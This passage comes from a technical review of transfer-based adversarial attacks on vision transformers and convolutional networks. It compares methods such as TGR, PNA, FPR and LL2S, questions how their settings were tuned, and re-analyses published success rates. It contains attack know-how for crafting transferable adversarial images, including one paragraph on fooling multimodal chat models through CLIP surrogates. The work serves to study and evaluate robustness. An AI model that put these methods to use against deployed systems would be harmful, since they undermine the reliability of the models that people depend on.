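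MTE alone gains nearly 27 points on transformers and 29 on convolutional networks, within a few points of AMD's gains, even though AMD is built on randomness and MTE uses none. This is a problem for the simple version of the overfitting view, in which the attacker needs random variation. A broader version, in which any sufficiently large departure from the fixed surrogate will do, is consistent with these results but predicts much less.

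Also surprisingly, ordinary dropout gains only 4 points on transformers, even though it too varies the surrogate in the same blocks. Ren and colleagues conclude that removing attention maps destroys useful information. That may be true, but AMD also keeps little of the information in a map. More likely, AMD does better because it still lets every token receive an average of the other tokens' values.

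An easy control would be to draw the random factors once and keep them for all ten steps. If the fixed network is the problem, this should remove most of AMD's gain. If the gain remained, it would come from the altered attention itself, not from the variation between steps. None of the papers on random surrogates discussed here reports this comparison.

FPR also combines with attacks that vary the input, but the results are uneven. On convolutional networks, it reached 90.4% with SIA, which applies different random transformations to different blocks of the image. With variance tuning it scored 81.7%, lower than the 83.8% it reached with ordinary momentum.

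### Four surrogates, each in three random versions

An attacker with several surrogates can vary each of them. The attack in *ViT-EnsembleAttack* starts from ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a distilled version of DeiT-B, and makes three altered versions of each:

- **Head dropping.** Each head draws a number between 0 and 1, and the attack sets the head's attention map to zero if the number is below a threshold $\tau$.
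- **Attention scaling.** The attack multiplies every entry of the attention map by its own random factor between $s-\xi$ and $s+\xi$.
- **MLP mixing.** The attack replaces the MLP's output $F$ by $(1-\rho)F + \rho F'$, where $F'$ is a randomly permuted copy of $F$.

The developers tune $\tau$, $s$, $\xi$ and $\rho$ separately for each surrogate with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new value based on earlier results. For each value, they make examples on the altered surrogate and measure how often these fool the other three surrogates, unaltered. The search runs 50 trials per version. Too much randomness lowers the score, so the search finds the point where it starts to hurt.

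Two further changes don't involve randomness. The attack gives surrogates with a low loss a larger weight in the ensemble, so that it still targets the models it hasn't yet fooled. It also triples the usual step size, from 1.6 to 4.8, so a colour value can reach its limit in four steps. The table gives the developers' ablation, averaged over several base attacks.

| Parts in use | Transformers (%) | Convolutional networks (%) |
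|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| Reweighting only | 78.6 | 52.6 |
| Larger steps only | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Random versions only | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| Random versions and larger steps | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| All three | 98.4 | 88.3 |

The random versions contribute most, adding 30.7 points on convolutional networks, but larger steps alone add 17.4. An ensemble of four models is harder to fool than one, and the plain version of the attack had not converged after ten steps, since it fooled ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B on fewer than 80% of images even though it had their weights. Part of the weak transfer therefore came from an unfinished attack rather than from overfitting.

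The attack also uses six times the computation of the plain ensemble, because it runs each surrogate in three random versions, twice per step. The developers correctly point out that repeating an unaltered model would return the same gradient each time, but the attacker could use the same computation to take gradients at nearby images, as variance tuning does. A comparison with equal computation would show how much of the gain comes from altering the models.

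Leaving out MLP mixing hurt more than leaving out either of the other two versions. The developers attribute this to overlap between head dropping and attention scaling, which both act on attention, so the versions resemble one another without MLP mixing. If so, attention is not a special place to add randomness, which is what the overfitting view would predict.

### Five ways to use redundancy

Liu and colleagues combined the largest collection of changes in one attack, LL2S, after testing each change on ViT-B/16 with the momentum attack.

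The simplest is to drop attention weights at random. A mask $M$ of zeros and ones multiplies the scores before the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{D_h}} \odot M\right)V .$$

As printed, this operation doesn't drop any connections. A score of zero becomes $e^0 = 1$ inside the softmax, so the connection remains. Suppose a token has scores of 4, 1 and −2 for three others, which give weights of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. Masking the strongest connection lowers its weight to 0.260, while masking the weakest raises its weight from 0.002 to 0.017. To remove a connection, the attacker would have to set its score to minus infinity. If the code follows the formula, the operation moves weight from strong connections to weak ones, which again flattens the attention map.

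Success on the surrogate, ViT-B/16, stays high until the drop ratio reaches about 0.4 and then declines. Success on the other models rises and then falls, with a peak that depends on the target. An attacker can measure the decline on the surrogate but not the peak on the target, so 0.4 is at best a rough upper limit.

Head permutation swaps attention maps between heads but leaves the values in place, so one head's map weights another head's values. Unlike SAPR's shuffle, this changes what attention computes. Liu and colleagues varied the probability of permuting each layer and the share of its heads that are swapped. Increasing both generally improved transfer, but swapping all heads in half of the layers made it worse.

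Clean tokens apply PatchOut's idea inside the network. At each block, the attacker appends some tokens from the unperturbed image to the perturbed ones to anchor the representation. Ratios between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best for most targets, and the gains flattened or reversed above about 0.4. PatchOut's best setting leaves a similar share of patches clean (34%), but it replaces perturbed patches, while LL2S adds clean tokens to the perturbed ones.

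For the MLP, Liu and colleagues average the outputs of several copies with different dropout masks, drawing the number of copies at random up to a maximum $E$. A dropout rate of 0.3 was best for every $E$ from 1 to 5, and 0.5 was too high. More copies consistently helped, which is slightly odd if the benefit comes from randomness, because averaging more copies brings the output closer to that of the full MLP. The extra copies seem to help by making the gradient steadier.

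The suitable dropout rate also depends on the surrogate. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attacks multimodal chat models using dropout in three CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Its best schedule raises the cap on the dropout rate from 10% to 15% in the largest surrogate and from 5% to 10% in the two smaller ones. The attack success rate was 81.4% with this schedule and 72.7% to 75.8% with the alternatives.

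The last component involves training. The attacker appends extra tokens $z_r$ to the input and adjusts them so that the surrogate resists attack, then attacks the hardened surrogate:

$$\min_{z_r} \max_{\delta} J(f(x+\delta;\, z_r), y) .$$

The attacker can learn these robust tokens separately for each image, or learn them once on a small set of images and reuse them for all others. The momentum attack averages 54.09% without them.

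| Number of robust tokens | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned for each image (%) | 52.89 | 58.45 | 62.68 | 63.29 | 66.68 | 68.33 |
| Learned once for all images (%) | 28.45 | 21.88 | 27.03 | 50.58 | 66.40 | 69.76 |

Shared tokens are harmful in small numbers and outperform the others only at 400. With 400 added, the surrogate processes 597 tokens instead of 197, and its attention maps have about nine times as many entries. Like MTE and the L2 term, robust tokens improve transfer without random variation during the attack.

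LL2S chooses among the operations during the attack, using a table that holds the probability of picking each operation in each block. At every step it samples operations from the table, measures the loss, and uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning technique, to make the choices that led to a high loss more likely. The loss is computed on the surrogate, so the procedure favours operations that make the surrogate easy to fool, which may not be the ones that help transfer. It also has to learn 48 probabilities, for four operations in each of twelve blocks, from only ten noisy losses per image. Liu and colleagues don't compare the learned choice with a uniformly random one, and I expect the two to perform about the same.

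The combined attack is nevertheless strong. Liu and colleagues include the surrogate in their averages for some attacks but not others, so the next table gives averages recalculated over the seven other models. PGN, a general attack that searches for flat regions of the loss surface, does not alter the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Momentum (%) | TGR (%) | FPR (%) | PGN (%) | LL2S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
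| ViT-B/16 | 47.9 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
| PiT-B | 44.6 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 87.4 |
| Swin-T | 34.4 | – | – | 83.3 | 88.9 |

LL2S beats PGN by 6 to 12 points. The rest of the table is weaker evidence for surrogate refinement, since PGN beats both TGR and FPR without using anything specific to transformers.

### Which models the settings were tuned on

Methods that randomize the surrogate must set how much randomness to use. A transfer attacker can't tune that amount by measuring success on the target model, but most of these papers did.

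| Method | Settings | Models used to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| PatchOut and L2 term | Number of patches, $\lambda$ | The transformer targets of the main results |
| SAPR | One threshold per surrogate | 60 black-box models, of the same kinds as the reported targets |
| FPR | Set of blocks, $d$, $s$ and $\eta$ per surrogate | The reported targets |
| *ViT-EnsembleAttack* | $\tau$, $s$, $\xi$ and $\rho$ per surrogate | The other three surrogates, on 4,000 separate images |
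| LL2S | Drop ratios, number of copies, number of tokens | The reported targets |

The overlap between the models used for tuning and those used for evaluation is visible in the reported numbers for FPR and LL2S. The averages in FPR's test of block sets match those in its main results to one decimal place, and the momentum baseline in LL2S's test of robust tokens matches its main results in the same way. Wei and colleagues tuned only on transformers, so their results on convolutional networks are less affected by this problem. The ensemble attack is the only method whose random settings an attacker could have found without the target models, although its developers chose the step size and number of repetitions by average success on those models.

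Tuning one threshold on 60 models probably inflates SAPR's results very little. FPR has more room to overfit, because there are 792 ways to choose five blocks out of twelve. With five randomly chosen blocks on ViT-B, FPR reached 67.7% on transformers and 70.7% on convolutional networks, which is 17 and 13 points below the chosen set. This is also about 10 points below MTE alone, so using AMD in the wrong blocks does harm. The choice matters less on DeiT-B, where using random blocks lowers the results by 2 to 3 points. On ViT-B, removing any single block from the chosen set lowers them by at most about 4 points.

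FPR did much worse when another group ran it. Liu and colleagues found that its examples from ViT-B/16 fooled VGG-16 on 66.6% of images and Swin-T on 71.0%, compared with 87.6% and 88.5% in Ren and colleagues' experiments. The momentum attack's results differed between the two studies by only about one point on VGG-16 and hardly at all on Swin-T, so a difference in test images is unlikely to explain the gap. Different pretrained weights could explain it, since the best blocks for one set of weights need not be the best for another.

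## Whether the four explanations describe one effect

The attacks built on the four explanations overlap. TGR weakens the attention gradient that PNA removes, FPR's memory of earlier tokens shrinks the gradient through the attention and MLP parts, and PatchOut's L2 term has much of the same effect as momentum. If all the attacks relied on one effect, a single simple change to the surrogate's gradient should reproduce most of their gains, and combining the attacks should add little. The published results allow a rough check of both predictions.

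### Shrinking a branch favours the skip path

The simplest candidate for a shared effect is that of the skip gradient method (SGM). *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang et al., 2020) attacked a ResNet-18 and removed the gradient of its last two residual modules, so the gradient there flowed only through the skip connections. The attack's success rate on VGG-19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. SGM is a gentler version that multiplies the gradient of every residual module by a decay factor $\gamma$ below 1.

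Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extended SGM to vision transformers, where each block has two branches beside its skip connections. Write $\mathcal{A}'$ for the derivative of a block's attention part and $\mathcal{M}'$ for that of its MLP part. The block then multiplies the gradient by

$$(1+\gamma \mathcal{M}')(1+\gamma \mathcal{A}') = 1 + \gamma \mathcal{A}' + \gamma \mathcal{M}' + \gamma^2 \mathcal{M}'\mathcal{A}' .$$

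The gradient that reaches the image through $k$ branches is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The sign step ignores the gradient's overall size, so shrinking the branches has the same effect as enlarging the skip path by $1/\gamma$.

PNA and TGR fit the same formula, but by a rough estimate TGR contains a strong form of SGM and PNA contains almost none. If every branch returned as much gradient as the skip connection beside it, the average route through ViT-B/16, weighted by gradient size, would pass through 12 of the 24 branches. SGM with $\gamma = 0.6$, the standard setting of Wang, Mo and colleagues, would lower that average to 9. TGR keeps a quarter of the MLP gradient and three quarters of the value gradient, so its scaling factors would lower the average to about 7.5. PNA removes a term that is typically a twentieth of the value term, which would lower the average only to 11.9.

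Skip connections alone can carry the gradient back to the image in a ResNet, but not in a transformer such as ViT-B/16, which classifies from the class token. The class token receives information about the image only through attention, so a path that took every skip connection would end at the token's starting value and never reach a pixel. If $\gamma$ were zero for all attention parts, the image gradient would therefore be zero too.

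This probably explains a result that might seem to contradict PNA. Wang, Mo and colleagues tried separate decay factors, from 0.1 to 1, for the attention and MLP parts of ViT-B. Transfer was worse than with the ordinary attack when they discarded the attention gradients (presumably at 0.1, the lowest factor they tried). But they decayed the whole attention part, including the values, whereas PNA still lets gradients through the values.

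### How much of the gain the skip path explains

Zhang and colleagues included SGM among the baselines for TGR, so its gain can be compared with those of PNA and TGR. All the attacks use momentum. The table gives each method's average gain over the momentum attack alone, in percentage points, on the seven transformers other than the surrogate and on four normally trained convolutional networks.

| Surrogate | SGM, transformers | PNA, transformers | TGR, transformers | SGM, convolutional | PNA, convolutional | TGR, convolutional |
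|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 19.9 | −1.2 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| PiT-B | 24.9 | 27.2 | 42.0 | 12.1 | 22.6 | 35.9 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 14.7 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Visformer-S | −5.2 | 12.4 | 20.2 | −3.4 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
| Average | 10.0 | 15.4 | 24.2 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 20.4 |

Against transformers, SGM improves transfer about two fifths as much as TGR does. Against convolutional networks, it improves transfer only about an eighth as much, and it makes transfer worse on two of the four surrogates. A general preference for the skip path could therefore explain a good part of TGR's advantage against transformers but very little of its advantage against convolutional networks.

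PNA gains more than SGM on three surrogates but hardly changes the weight of the skip path, so its gain must come from something else.

SGM appears to help more when the attack doesn't use momentum. When Wei and colleagues added SGM to the plain iterative attack, average success on normally trained convolutional networks rose from 14.2% to 31.7%. Momentum thus also seems to provide most of the benefit that SGM offers against these networks.

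Wang, Mo and colleagues ran SGM, TGR and a third attack, VDC, individually on ViT-B, then combined SGM with each of the other two. They used 5,000 images, ten steps of size 2 and a budget of 16. The next table shows the average success rates over seven convolutional networks and, separately, over three transformers (ConViT-B, TNT-S and the hybrid Visformer-S).

| Attack on ViT-B | Convolutional (%) | Convolutional, with SGM (%) | Transformers (%) | Transformers, with SGM (%) |
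|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| VDC | 12.4 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| TGR | 16.1 | 18.4 | 26.3 | 27.1 |

Over all ten targets, SGM alone gains 3.6 points and TGR 7.1, so the skip path reaches half of TGR's gain. That may be too low. Wang, Mo and colleagues configured each attack as its inventors had, and TGR's inventors used momentum. If TGR kept its momentum here, some of the 7.1 points belong to momentum. (Elsewhere in the same table, two unrelated attacks have identical success rates on all ten targets, which looks like a copying error. The rows used here show no such sign.)

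Adding SGM to TGR is more informative. On transformers, SGM adds 5.1 points to PGD but only 0.8 to TGR, as expected if TGR already provides nearly all of SGM's effect. A ceiling on the success rate can't explain the small gain, because three quarters of the examples still fail. On convolutional networks, SGM adds 2.9 points to PGD and 2.2 to TGR, so the gains from SGM and TGR are mostly separate there.

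Neither experiment separates the effect of TGR's scaling from that of its zeroing. Comparing TGR using only its three scaling factors with TGR using only zeroing would separate them, and is easy to run.

The module-wise test suggests why TGR's MLP factor does little by itself. Wang, Mo and colleagues found no improvement from decaying only the MLP gradients of ViT-B, and TGR's MLP component alone gained only about a point on transformers. In the formula above, decaying only the MLP gradients also raises the weight of the attention branch relative to the MLP. If part of the attention gradient is specific to the surrogate, the attacker then gains from the skip path but loses through attention. If the attention gradient were already reduced, only the gain would remain, and TGR's MLP component does add more when combined with that reduction. This explanation depends on both the skip-path argument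 and the view behind PNA.

### Parts of a perturbation that depend on one another

Wei and colleagues also attributed PNA's success to weaker interactions between patches, and this explanation could apply to several of the other attacks. It rests on a 2020 paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, which found that perturbations transfer worse when their parts interact strongly. Suppose a change to a dog's ear and a change to its paw fool the surrogate only when both are present. Another model may be sensitive to only one of them, and then the whole effect is lost. If each change instead contributed half the effect independently, half would remain.

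The measure of this dependence is the Shapley interaction index, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Treat the patches of the perturbation as players, and let $v(S)$ be how far the surrogate moves towards a wrong answer when the attacker applies only the patches in the set $S$. For patches $i$ and $j$ out of $n$, the index is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\Big].$$

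The bracket is the effect of adding both patches to those in $S$, minus the sum of the effects of adding each one separately. The fractions turn the sum over $S$ into an average.

In an example with three patches, the ear and the paw each move the surrogate by 1 alone, and together they move it by 5. Without the third patch, the bracket is $5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3$. The third patch moves the surrogate by 2 alone, and the total is 3 when either the ear or the paw is added and 4 when both are. With the third patch present, the bracket is therefore $4 - 3 - 3 + 2 = 0$. Each case has a weight of one half, so the index is 1.5. A positive index means the two patches depend on each other, and zero means their effects add up.

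This plausibly explains PNA. With the attention map frozen, attention is a linear operation on the tokens, so the gradient leaves out any gain from altering how one patch attends to another. It also fits SGM, since a skip connection is linear too. PatchOut fits best, because it tests the perturbation on a random two thirds of its patches at every step, much as the index averages over subsets. Suppose again that the changes to the ear and the paw achieve 5 together and 1 each alone. With 130 of 196 patches drawn, they achieve about 2.6 on average. Two independent changes that achieve 2.5 each would average 3.3, so PatchOut would favour them, although both pairs achieve 5 when all the patches are used.

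However, none of the papers on transformer attacks discussed here reports a measured interaction. Wei and colleagues write that PNA prevents patches from interacting strongly "as measured by the Shapley interaction index", but give no values of the index for PNA or any other attack. The claim that these methods reduce interactions is therefore an inference from how they work. A 14 × 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of patches and about $10^{58}$ sets $S$ for each pair, so a measurement would have to sample them.

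Wei and colleagues provide one indirect test. They ran IR, an attack proposed in the 2020 paper that penalises interactions while it makes the perturbation, on their four transformer surrogates. Its success rate averaged 27.1% on transformers and 14.5% on normally trained convolutional networks, compared with 26.2% and 14.2% for the plain iterative attack. IR thus gained less than one percentage point, while PNA raised ViT-B/16's success on other transformers by more than 12 points.

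This weakens the hypothesis as an explanation of transformer attacks but does not refute it, because IR may not have lowered the interactions much on a transformer. Wei and colleagues kept IR's original settings, which its inventors chose for convolutional networks. A fair test would estimate the index for perturbations made with momentum, PNA, PatchOut and TGR and check whether it predicts their success. The perturbations would need the same L2 norm, because larger changes interact more strongly in any nonlinear model.

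The hypothesis also explains less about self-ensemble, which attacks the class tokens of several blocks, because nothing in that loss discourages patches from working together.

### An attack that adds attention gradients

Virtual Dense Connection (VDC), an attack published in 2024, seems to do the opposite of PNA. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but adds connections between blocks in the backward pass, so that gradients from deeper attention maps and MLP blocks flow directly into earlier ones. The attention map of block 3, for example, receives its own gradient plus gradients from the maps of later blocks. These gradients can be added because every map in a plain vision transformer has the same shape, 197 × 197 for each head. VDC's developers nevertheless report better transfer, and Wang, Mo and colleagues also found a gain in their test. On ViT-B, VDC beat PGD by 2.4 points on convolutional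 networks and by 4.7 on transformers.

This should not happen if every gradient that passes through an attention map were harmful. One could defend PNA by supposing that the harm comes from shallow maps and that the added gradients come from better ones. But that would contradict the rationale for ATT, which truncates deep gradients on the grounds that deep attention is more specific to one model than shallow attention is.

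The skip-path argument reconciles the explanations better. A virtual connection from block 9 to block 3 bypasses everything in between, so the added gradient takes a shorter route to the image. VDC would then help for the same reason as SGM, even though it uses attention maps. The results partly support this, since SGM adds 5.1 points to PGD on transformers but only 2.6 to VDC, which suggests that about half of the effect is shared. VDC also gains slightly less than SGM alone on both kinds of target, so it is not evidence that attention gradients are especially useful.

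Alternatively, VDC's gain may come from the MLP gradients, and the attention gradients may contribute nothing or even reduce it. Running the MLP half alone would settle this. PNA could be combined with the MLP half, but not with the attention half, because PNA blocks any gradient that enters an attention map.

I would therefore reject only the strong form of PNA's explanation. The exact attention gradient may still point in directions specific to the surrogate, as PNA's results suggest, while a sum of attention gradients from several blocks may not. But VDC shows that a method can improve transfer without removing the attention gradient.

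### What happens when attacks are combined

Wei and colleagues call the combination of PNA, PatchOut and the L2 term the dual attack, and they added it to both momentum and SGM. The table gives average success rates in per cent. With SGM, the decay factor of 0.5 appears to apply only to the MLP gradients, since PNA already handles the attention gradients.

| Attack | Transformers | Normally trained convolutional networks | Convolutional networks trained to resist attacks |
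|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 26.2 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| Momentum | 49.1 | 35.6 | 21.5 |
| SGM | 52.3 | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| Dual attack | 58.7 | 42.6 | 22.4 |
| Dual attack with momentum | 59.7 | 48.8 | 30.1 |
| Dual attack with SGM | 63.5 | 52.3 | 31.4 |

SGM's success rate on normally trained convolutional networks rises from 31.73% to 52.31% when it is combined with the dual attack. Wei and colleagues present this as a result for ViT-B/16, but 31.73% is exactly SGM's average over their four surrogates, and the momentum figures also match their four-surrogate averages. The results for the combined attacks are probably averages too. If they are for ViT-B/16 alone, the 20.6-point rise comes from comparing different surrogates and means little.

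On the likelier reading, momentum adds 22.9 points on transformers by itself but only 1.0 on top of the dual attack. This favours the view that the attack overfits one fixed network, because momentum and the dual attack's L2 term both carry earlier movements forward and may correct the same weakness. SGM also overlaps with the dual attack, adding 26.1 points alone and 4.8 on top of it. The overlap is smaller on normally trained convolutional networks, where SGM adds 17.5 points alone and 9.7 on top of the dual attack, and momentum adds 21.4 alone and 6.2 on top of it.

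SGM's MLP decay still helps after PNA has removed the attention gradient, so attention gradients can't be the whole problem. Like the module-wise test, this result suggests that the skip path also contributes.

Zhang and colleagues added PatchOut to their attacks on ViT-B/16 and found the same difference between targets. On transformers (including the surrogate), PatchOut raises the success rate of the momentum attack by 5.1 points, PNA by 3.4 and TGR by 2.4. On convolutional networks, the gains are 2.4, 3.9 and 4.0 points. Stronger attacks therefore gain less from PatchOut against transformers and more against convolutional networks. Some of the decline on transformers may be a ceiling effect, since TGR already fools several of them on 85% of images. But combining SGM with TGR produces the same pattern at much lower success rates.

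So the methods partly replace one another when the target is a transformer, and come closer to complementing one another when it is a convolutional network. One possible reason is that one improvement is enough for a perturbation to exploit the structure that two transformers share, while transferring to a convolutional network takes several. No experiment here tests this directly.

### Token gradient regularisation on a ResNet

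Applying a method to an architecture without tokens is another way to test the explanation for why it works. Zhang and colleagues applied TGR to the feature maps inside a ResNet-v2-152 and attacked four convolutional networks, two of them trained to resist attacks. The published table omits the momentum attack's result on Inception-v3.

| Target | Momentum (%) | Variance tuning (%) | TGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
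| Inception-v3 | – | 66.3 | 75.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training | 18.5 | 33.4 | 29.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 21.5 | 17.2 |

TGR beats momentum by 5.5 to 16.8 points where both results exist. It leads variance tuning by about 9 points on the normally trained networks and trails it by about 4 on the others, for an average lead of 2.6. Zhang and colleagues call TGR and variance tuning similar, which is fair for the average but leaves out the difference between the two groups of networks.

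The result counts against any explanation of TGR that depends entirely on attention, because this surrogate has none. It favours the view that extreme gradients mislead an attack, in feature maps as well as in tokens. However, the skip connections in ResNet-v2-152 could also explain the gain. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SGM raised the momentum attack's success from a ResNet-50 to VGG-16 by 15.3 points, about as much as TGR gains here on the normally trained Inception-ResNet-v2. If TGR's scaling factors acted on the residual branches, TGR would have become SGM with some zeroing added. If they acted on the feature maps after each addition, they would have shrunk the skip and residual gradients equally, which would not have changed the sign step. Zhang and colleagues do not say where in the ResNet the factors acted, or whether they used them at all.

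## Whether the gains hold against convolutional networks

Each group tested its attack in its own set-up, mostly against other transformers. Wang and colleagues compared the main attacks in their 2026 benchmark, using the same images, a budget of 16 and ten steps for each. They used a ViT as the surrogate and included four convolutional networks among the targets. The table gives success rates in per cent, with averages for the four convolutional networks and for the three other transformers.

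| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Average, convolutional | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Average, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 47.3 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| SAPR | 49.2 | 74.5 | 69.1 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 62.8 |
| TGR | 57.9 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
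| Self-ensemble with refinement | 48.9 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 63.8 | 69.2 | 41.5 | 51.1 | 66.6 | 53.1 |
| ATT | 61.1 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 63.0 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 81.6 | 75.0 |
| FPR | 56.6 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 70.9 | 73.1 | 54.6 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
| LL2S | 76.8 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 80.6 | 84.1 | 92.7 | 85.8 |

For most of these attacks, convolutional networks were about as easy to fool as other transformers. TGR's success rate differs by less than half a point between the two groups. This is surprising because in the original TGR experiments, examples from ViT-B/16 fooled other transformers on 69.8% of images but four normally trained convolutional networks on only 42.7%.

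Much of the difference comes from the choice of targets. VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 are the easiest convolutional targets for every attack in the table. On ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 alone, TGR averages 59.7%. Wang and colleagues also count images that the target misclassifies without any attack as successes. They don't report those error rates, but the success rate of the weakest iterative attack from ResNet-50 is a rough upper limit on them, since an attack seldom corrects a mistake. That rate is 36.5% on VGG-16, 33.6% on MobileNet-v2 and 17.7% on Inception-v3, so clean errors could account for anywhere from a small part to a good part of the high scores on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2.

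Self-ensemble with refinement uses its own trained surrogate and fools the benchmark's ViT on only 66.3% of images, while the other attacks fool it on 95% or more. Its weak results on PiT and Visformer may therefore be due as much to the surrogate as to the method.

### The missing momentum baseline

The benchmark doesn't include a momentum attack from the ViT, so its table isn't enough to work out how much any of these methods gained. Liu and colleagues ran the momentum attack from ViT-B/16 on the same eight architectures with the same budget, and they also ran variance tuning and PGN. The next table lists their averages beside the benchmark's, again in per cent and without the surrogate.

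| Attack from a ViT | Convolutional, Liu and colleagues | Convolutional, benchmark | Transformers, Liu and colleagues | Transformers, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 49.5 | – | 45.8 | – |
| Variance tuning | 57.5 | – | 60.4 | – |
| PGN | 73.3 | – | 77.0 | – |
| TGR | 63.5 | 68.9 | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| FPR | 59.9 | 73.1 | 62.6 | 64.2 |
| LL2S | 84.8 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 85.8 |

The momentum attack already fools the convolutional networks slightly more often than the transformers. TGR adds 14 points on convolutional networks in Liu and colleagues' figures, or 19 if the benchmark's figure for TGR is compared with their figure for the momentum attack. So the gains carry over to convolutional networks, at least to these four.

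Liu and colleagues' results and the benchmark agree almost exactly on LL2S but differ by 13 points on FPR against convolutional networks. As in the comparison with Ren and colleagues, Liu and colleagues seem to have run a weaker form of FPR, and perhaps of TGR too. This matters for their headline result, because LL2S's lead over FPR on convolutional networks is 25 points in their own experiments but 11 in the benchmark.

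In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, PGN still beats TGR and FPR when only the convolutional networks are counted, averaging 73.3%. Even with the benchmark's higher figures, TGR, ATT and self-ensemble with refinement fall short of that average, and FPR only equals it. LL2S is the only attack built for transformers that clearly beats PGN here, by 11 points. The comparison is rough because it mixes results from two studies.

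### Variance tuning and the choice of surrogate

Variance tuning is a weaker rival than PGN, but it has been available since 2021, before any of the four explanations had produced much beyond its first attack. Zhang and colleagues included it among their baselines for TGR. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, momentum reaches 31.7%, PNA 42.7%, variance tuning 43.1% and TGR 47.5%. With the hybrid PiT-B as the surrogate, the same attacks reach 36.3%, 59.3%, 47.3% and 72.1%. Averages over their four normally trained convolutional targets follow the same pattern:

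| Surrogate | Momentum (%) | Variance tuning (%) | PNA (%) | TGR (%) | TGR's lead over variance tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29.0 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 42.7 | 1.4 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 54.0 | 1.6 |
| Visformer-S (hybrid) | 40.8 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 10.1 |
| PiT-B (hybrid) | 32.0 | 44.2 | 54.6 | 68.0 | 23.8 |

On the two plain transformers, TGR's lead over variance tuning is about 15 images in 1,000, and PNA has no lead. Nearly all of the advantage against convolutional networks comes from the hybrids. The pattern held when Zhang and colleagues added PatchOut to every attack, with TGR leading by 3.9 points on ViT-B/16 and 22.7 on PiT-B.

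Hybrids resemble convolutional networks in having pooling or convolution stages, but this can't be the full explanation, because the momentum attack from PiT-B does only 3 points better than from ViT-B/16, and worse than from CaiT-S/24. It seems more likely that something in PiT's ordinary gradient is unusually bad for transfer and that PNA and TGR remove it. PiT-B was also the worst of the four surrogates for the momentum attack on other transformers, and the one on which TGR gained most.

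Liu and colleagues also used PiT-B as a surrogate but did not find the large gain. Against Inception-v3, variance tuning reached 55.1% and TGR 57.6%, so TGR led by 2.5 points instead of 24.8. Their version of TGR may again have been weak. The PiT-B result is best treated as one group's finding until someone repeats the experiment with the original code on both sets of targets.

Changing the surrogate can improve transfer as much as changing the attack. On these targets, moving from ViT-B/16 to CaiT-S/24 adds 14.7 points to the plain momentum attack, while keeping ViT-B/16 and switching to TGR adds 13.7. An attacker who can't test surrogates on the target can still pick one that transferred well to many other models.

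TGR and PNA do need less computation than variance tuning. Like the momentum attack, they compute one gradient per step, or ten per image. Variance tuning computes one for each neighbour it samples, usually 20 per step, so it needs about 200 per image. PNA comes within 3 points of variance tuning on three of the four surrogates with about a twentieth of the computation. This saving matters for making a million adversarial examples, but less for a test of 1,000 images. An attacker with spare computation could also combine variance tuning with TGR or PNA, since it works with any gradient, but Zhang and colleagues did not report that combination.

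### Whether transformers make better surrogates

Liu and colleagues write that adversarial examples made on vision transformers tend to transfer better than those made on convolutional networks, and that attacking transformers from a convolutional surrogate "remains notably challenging". In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues found weak transfer from transformers, which seems to contradict the first claim.

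Mahmood and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured similar transfer rates from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50, 44.0% and 39.4% respectively, but the comparison changed. Mahmood and colleagues compared their figure with transfer between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, two networks of the same design. Transfer between unrelated convolutional networks is much weaker. In the benchmark, the momentum attack from ResNet-50 fools Inception-v3 on 37.4% of images, less than the 42.2% that Liu and colleagues report from ViT-B/16.

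A fairer comparison uses the same attack with each surrogate and excludes both surrogates from the targets. The next table does this for two groups of targets, with VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 in one and PiT, Visformer and Swin in the other. The results are in per cent. Those for the ResNet-50 surrogate come from the benchmark, and those for the ViT-B/16 surrogate come from Liu and colleagues.

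| Attack | ResNet-50 to convolutional | ViT-B/16 to convolutional | ResNet-50 to transformers | ViT-B/16 to transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 49.6 | 52.8 | 25.6 | 45.8 |
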